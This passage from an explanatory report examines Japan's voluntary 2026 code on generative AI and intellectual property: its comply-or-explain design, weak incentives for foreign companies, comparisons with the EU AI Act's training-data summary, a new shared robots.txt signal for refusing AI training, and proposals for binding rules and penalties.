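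Under "comply or explain", customers, investors and the public are supposed to judge a company's explanation and treat the company accordingly. No official decides whether the explanation is good enough. In the Cabinet Office translation, the adopted code expresses the hope that "market principles" will reward companies with excellent practices.

The law firm Miyake gave companies similar advice in its seminar slides on the draft of 18 August, *生成AI知財プリンシプル・コード* (2026). The firm told corporate legal departments that they could not ignore the code, because the list would let markets and business partners see how each company had responded. It also advised companies to prepare for questions from partners, rights holders and users.

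Suppose a bank is choosing between two chatbots, and only one of the suppliers answers URL inquiries. The bank mainly wants to avoid publishing something that infringes copyright, so it will look at the suppliers' output filters and ask who pays if someone sues. It may also care about Principle 3, which lets users ask about suspicious output. It has little reason to care whether an illustrator gets an answer under Principle 2. Pressure from customers could therefore lead suppliers to follow the parts of the code that protect customers while doing almost nothing for artists.

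Government purchasing might have more influence. 春夏冬 reported after filing opened that the Digital Agency is considering changes to its guidelines on government use of generative AI and has not decided whether to include material from the code. If it does, ministries may start asking suppliers about their disclosures. A ministry can set conditions that an individual subscriber cannot, and it could ask whether a supplier responds to rights holders.

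Investors are harder to reach. In January the Japan Association of New Economy asked the government to let listed companies put their disclosures in the governance and securities reports they already publish. This would save work and put the information where investors look. But illustrators rarely read securities reports, and many start-ups don't publish them. The adopted code calls for disclosure on a website, which suits artists better, and a listed company can still link to that page from its annual report.

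### Why the Stewardship Code is a flattering comparison

The Financial Services Agency published Japan's Stewardship Code in February 2014 for institutional investors such as insurers, pension funds and asset managers. The code asks investors to monitor and talk to the companies they invest in, and to report how they vote their shares. By the end of May 2014, 127 investors had accepted it, and the number later passed 300. The agency has revised the code three times and keeps a public list of the investors that accept it, according to Mondo Visione's *Japan Financial Services Agency* (2026).

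The five AI companies that signed on one day cannot fairly be compared with the 127 investors that signed in three months, because the periods are too different. The bigger problem is that investors had reasons to sign that AI companies lack.

An asset manager's clients can take their money elsewhere. Japan's Government Pension Investment Fund, one of the world's largest pension funds, accepted the Stewardship Code and expects the managers it hires to take stewardship seriously. A manager that refuses could lose a very large client. Rights holders lack this leverage over AI companies, since most rights holders are not important customers and the companies can often use their work without a contract.

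Accepting the Stewardship Code also carries fairly little legal risk. Publishing a voting policy does not usually help anyone sue an asset manager, but an AI company's answer to an inquiry about a URL might help someone sue the company.

Even where comply or explain is well established, companies write poor explanations. In July 2026 the Financial Services Agency reminded listed companies, in *コーポレートガバナンス・コードの改訂について*, that they need not comply with every principle of the Corporate Governance Code, which uses the same method as the AI code, and should sometimes choose to explain instead. But it warned that superficial, boilerplate explanations defeat the purpose. The Corporate Governance Code also has firmer backing, because stock exchange rules require listed companies to comply or explain, while an AI company is free to do neither under the AI code.

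Britain had trouble with poor statements under its own Stewardship Code. In 2016 the regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, sorted investors into tiers by the quality of their statements. The number in the top tier rose from about 40 to more than 120 during the exercise, as investors improved their statements. Japan's secretariat will not review AI companies' disclosures, but a university or a rights holders' association could grade them without a change to the code.

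### Do conscientious companies pay for the others?

The electronics industry association JEITA and the commercial broadcasters disagreed about most of the draft, but in April both worried that the burden would fall on the companies that follow the code. JEITA said the costs of explanation and disclosure would fall most heavily on the most conscientious companies. The broadcasters said the burden must not fall only on companies that take the code seriously, and that Japanese companies must not be disadvantaged, according to the Cabinet Office minutes.

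Fukui, a panel member, said on 21 April that many Japanese companies were commenting as if they expected to follow the code, but that large foreign companies might claim to follow it and then offer explanations as a formality. He feared this would lead to unfair competition and a loss of Japanese control over data and the management of AI risks. The newspaper association already strongly suspected some services, mainly foreign ones, of ignoring the Agency for Cultural Affairs' guidance on AI and copyright.

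The first disclosures suggest that the code costs more for companies that agree to answer inquiries, and that Japanese and foreign companies can avoid this extra cost equally easily. A company can get onto the list most cheaply by publishing an overview and declining both kinds of inquiry, as Google and the Japanese company ABEJA did. SB Intuitions, also Japanese, agreed to answer, so it has to pay people to read inquiries and search its records.

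A commenter in the consultation asked for concrete measures so that companies that comply would not feel unfairly treated compared with those that only explain why they don't, or give no explanation. The final text contains no such measures, and a company that answers inquiries gets the same entry on the list as one that refuses them all.

JIPA suggested introducing the code in stages, starting with whatever foreign companies could accept. That might have put more companies on the list, but perhaps only with disclosures like Google's. A staged introduction would work better if the government also announced when the next stage would begin.

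Under the code, the secretariat will work with ministries and industry bodies to encourage filings, and the newspaper association wanted it to approach foreign companies directly. Persuasion may be slow. The digital publishers' representative told the panel that Japanese e-book publishers had dealt with overseas platforms for about 15 years under the rules of "Seattle", presumably meaning Amazon, as well as Japanese law. A publisher that needs the platform to sell its books has little leverage to insist on a Japanese code.

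### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act is the obvious alternative to a voluntary code. It requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train it, wherever the developer is located. The European Commission's guidelines treat a generative model as general-purpose if its training took more than about 10²³ calculations, so many small specialised models fall outside this requirement.

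The Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025. It covers the main types of data, the large public datasets and the names of crawlers, among other things. For data from the web, developers list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content they collected. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

| | Japan's code | EU duty to publish a summary |
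|---|---|---|
| Who discloses | Developers and providers of generative AI for the public, with exemptions | Developers of general-purpose models |
| Who can read it | Everyone can read the overview; only the inquirer gets the answer to an inquiry | Everyone |
| Detail about websites | Crawlers and types of data; an answer about a named address on request | Crawlers and a list of the domains that supplied the most content |
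| Penalty | None | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher |
| Position in late 2026 | Filing open since 26 October | In force for new models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

The European list could also help some Japanese rights holders, because anyone can read it. A developer that collected pages from a million domains would have to name 100,000 of them. A national newspaper would have a good chance of being named, but an illustrator with a small website would almost certainly be left out. She would learn more from an answer under Principle 2, if the company were willing to give one.

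The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon signed it in 2025, but none of them was on Japan's list on 27 October 2026. Meta refused to sign, and the Act still applies to it. The comparison suggests that large foreign companies are more willing to join a voluntary scheme when it helps them comply with a law they must obey anyway.

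### What each side made of the European comparison

At the hearing of 23 April, four months before adoption, panel member Yosuke Okada asked every organization whether the draft was stricter than, looser than or consistent with the EU's AI Act. He later explained that the panel had used the Act as a benchmark. The government wants Japan to be the easiest country to develop and use AI in, so panel members had debated whether its rules should ever be stricter than Europe's.

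JEITA called the draft inconsistent with EU law and stricter in many respects. It said that EU law has no equivalent of Principles 2 and 3, which cover inquiries, and limits disclosure to the authorities and to companies that build on a model. JEITA is right about inquiries. Its claim about limited disclosure is true of technical documents, but EU law also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

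ABEJA's lawyer, Furukawa, who has written about the Act for professionals, compared the two item by item and said that only the draft's items on training data matched EU law. A developer in Europe can give details of a model's architecture to its business customers under a confidentiality agreement, but under the Japanese draft it would publish them on a public website. Companies following the Code of Practice take measures such as obeying robots.txt but need not publish an account of each one. A company active in both markets would therefore need two sets of documents.

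That complaint about Principle 1 is reasonable, although the government's sample answer on architecture is only a few words long. Furukawa also denied that the EU represents the international mainstream, since hardly any country except South Korea had adopted a similar law. That matters less for the largest developers, which sell in Europe and must follow EU rules whatever other countries do.

The book publishers saw no need for Japan's code to match the EU's text and said it would be stranger if the two were identical. The broadcasters similarly wanted Japan to learn from foreign examples but fit the code to its own circumstances and industries.

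The record industry was the most favourable to the EU approach. The Recording Industry Association of Japan accepted a voluntary code as a start but hoped Japan would eventually require what the AI Act does. The international body IFPI pointed out that the Act's exceptions for open-source models do not excuse developers from disclosing training data.

The Japanese code calls for more disclosure than EU law, especially in answer to individual inquiries, but companies can refuse. The EU can punish a developer that publishes nothing, although its law requires less information about any particular site. For a newspaper facing a large foreign company, the EU's smaller but compulsory disclosure is probably worth more.

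### A shared way to refuse AI training

On 30 October 2026, four days after filing opened in Japan, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft each announced support for a common way for websites to refuse AI training. Until then, a site owner had to find the name of each company's crawler and write separate rules for it. Under the new proposal, one instruction in robots.txt covers every company that supports it, according to ITmedia NEWS's *AI学習への利用拒否をrobots.txtで一括指定へ OpenAIやGoogleなどが対応表明* (2026).

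The owner adds a section named "__usage_ai-training", which stands for a purpose rather than a particular crawler. In it, the owner writes "Disallow" to refuse training or "Allow" to permit it. A newspaper could refuse training for its whole site but allow it for a folder of press releases. If the owner specifies neither, companies treat the owner as having expressed no preference.

The instruction lets a site ask a crawler's operator not to train or fine-tune generative models on its pages. Crawlers can still download the pages, so a newspaper can refuse training without disappearing from search results. In April, the newspaper association had complained about crawlers with a single control for ordinary search and AI search. The new instruction does not solve that problem, because it does not cover services that look up an article while answering a question. Microsoft is adding a separate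 control for this use that leaves a site's place in Bing's results unchanged, and in June Google announced a similar opt-out for its AI search features.

| Company | Plan for the shared signal |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Support within the next few months |
| Google | Support in 2027; a refusal also counts as a refusal under Google-Extended unless the site has set that separately |
| Microsoft | Support from 1 February 2027, with settings for individual pages as well |
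| Anthropic | Work has begun, according to an employee, but will take time to reach all its services |

An Anthropic standards specialist wrote the proposal and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is a personal draft with no formal status there. The draft also lets companies prioritize their own controls or private contracts, so site owners will still need to read each company's rules.

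The internet company Cloudflare had taken a similar step in September, when it let customers refuse AI training while still allowing the same crawler to collect pages for search, as 岡田 (2026) reported in *AI学習は拒否、検索クロールは維持……Cloudflareの新機能「AI学習の不許可」 Google、Apple、Microsoftが対応*. Google, Apple and Microsoft support the setting.

Both measures show that large foreign companies will sometimes accept a common rule without a legal order. But the Japanese code probably had little to do with either measure. BSA had told the panel in April that technology companies and rights holders were already discussing a clearer signal at the IETF. Google said its decision reflected requests from publishers, civil society groups and regulators, and fitted the EU's Code of Practice, which recognises robots.txt as a way to opt out. ITmedia NEWS does not report that any company cited Japan's code.

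The signal is also much easier for companies to accept than URL inquiries, because it affects their future conduct and reveals nothing about models they have already trained. An author can use it to keep her next story out of future training, but it does not show whether her earlier work was used.

Individual artists on social networks still depend on the platform because they cannot edit its robots.txt. Microsoft's settings for individual pages might help, since a platform could use them to let each artist add a refusal to her own pages. The platform would have to choose to build that option, and other AI companies would have to agree to read the refusal.

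### Calls for binding rules

Before the code was adopted, several rights holders' bodies wanted a law if it failed. A commenter in the consultation proposed starting work on legislation if a certain number of companies ignored the code. None of them said how many refusals would count as failure, or how long the government should wait.

Fukui told the panel that even a minimal change in the law might make the code dramatically more effective, but he did not specify the change. One modest possibility would be a duty to keep a list of the domains from which training data came. Companies would not have to publish the list, but they could not turn away a rights holder because they had kept no record, and a court could order them to produce the list.

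JIPA wanted to keep the voluntary approach because AI changes too fast for fixed rules. That is a good reason to keep technical details out of a statute, but a weaker objection to a simple duty to keep records, which would still make sense if developers changed how they build their models.

According to the Cabinet Office minutes, the secretariat said on 18 August that legislation might follow if experience showed a need, but it gave no date or test for deciding. The secretariat may struggle to tell whether the need has arisen, because it does not review disclosures and companies need not report how many inquiries they refuse.

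Other legal changes might help rights holders without making the code binding. In June, *Japan's 2026 IP plan moves AI copyright, piracy battles into growth strategy* (Sekiguchi, 2026) reported that the government's intellectual property plan for 2026 set up work on stronger civil remedies and collective enforcement of rights. Collective enforcement could matter a great deal to illustrators, who often cannot afford to sue alone, but its value will depend on which kinds of claim it covers.

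### The plan to add penalties to the AI law

According to the law firm One Asia Lawyers' newsletter *日本の AI 法制* (2026), Japan's AI law of May 2025 has no penalties, and only one of its 28 articles, Article 7, is in substance addressed to companies. In January the Japan Association of New Economy asked which of these articles the code was based on, but the adopted text still cites only the law as a whole.

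In July 2026 the cabinet approved an AI plan that calls for constant review of the system, including this law. On 27 November a government panel outlined a bill that would strengthen the state's powers and introduce penalties. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the bill would require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji took this to be aimed at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

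Jiji's report of the outline contains nothing about training data, copyright or the code. On that evidence, the penalties would not apply to a company that refuses a URL inquiry or never files. The government has not yet finished the bill or submitted it to parliament, so its scope could change. So far, though, newspapers and artists have no reason to expect help from the bill.

The plan does weaken one argument for relying on persuasion. If the government is prepared to impose duties on OpenAI and Anthropic over cyberattacks, their being foreign cannot be its main reason for keeping disclosure voluntary. To require disclosure, it would still have to decide that rights holders' interests justify a legal duty, and companies would again argue that such a duty conflicts with the goal of making Japan the easiest country in which to develop AI.
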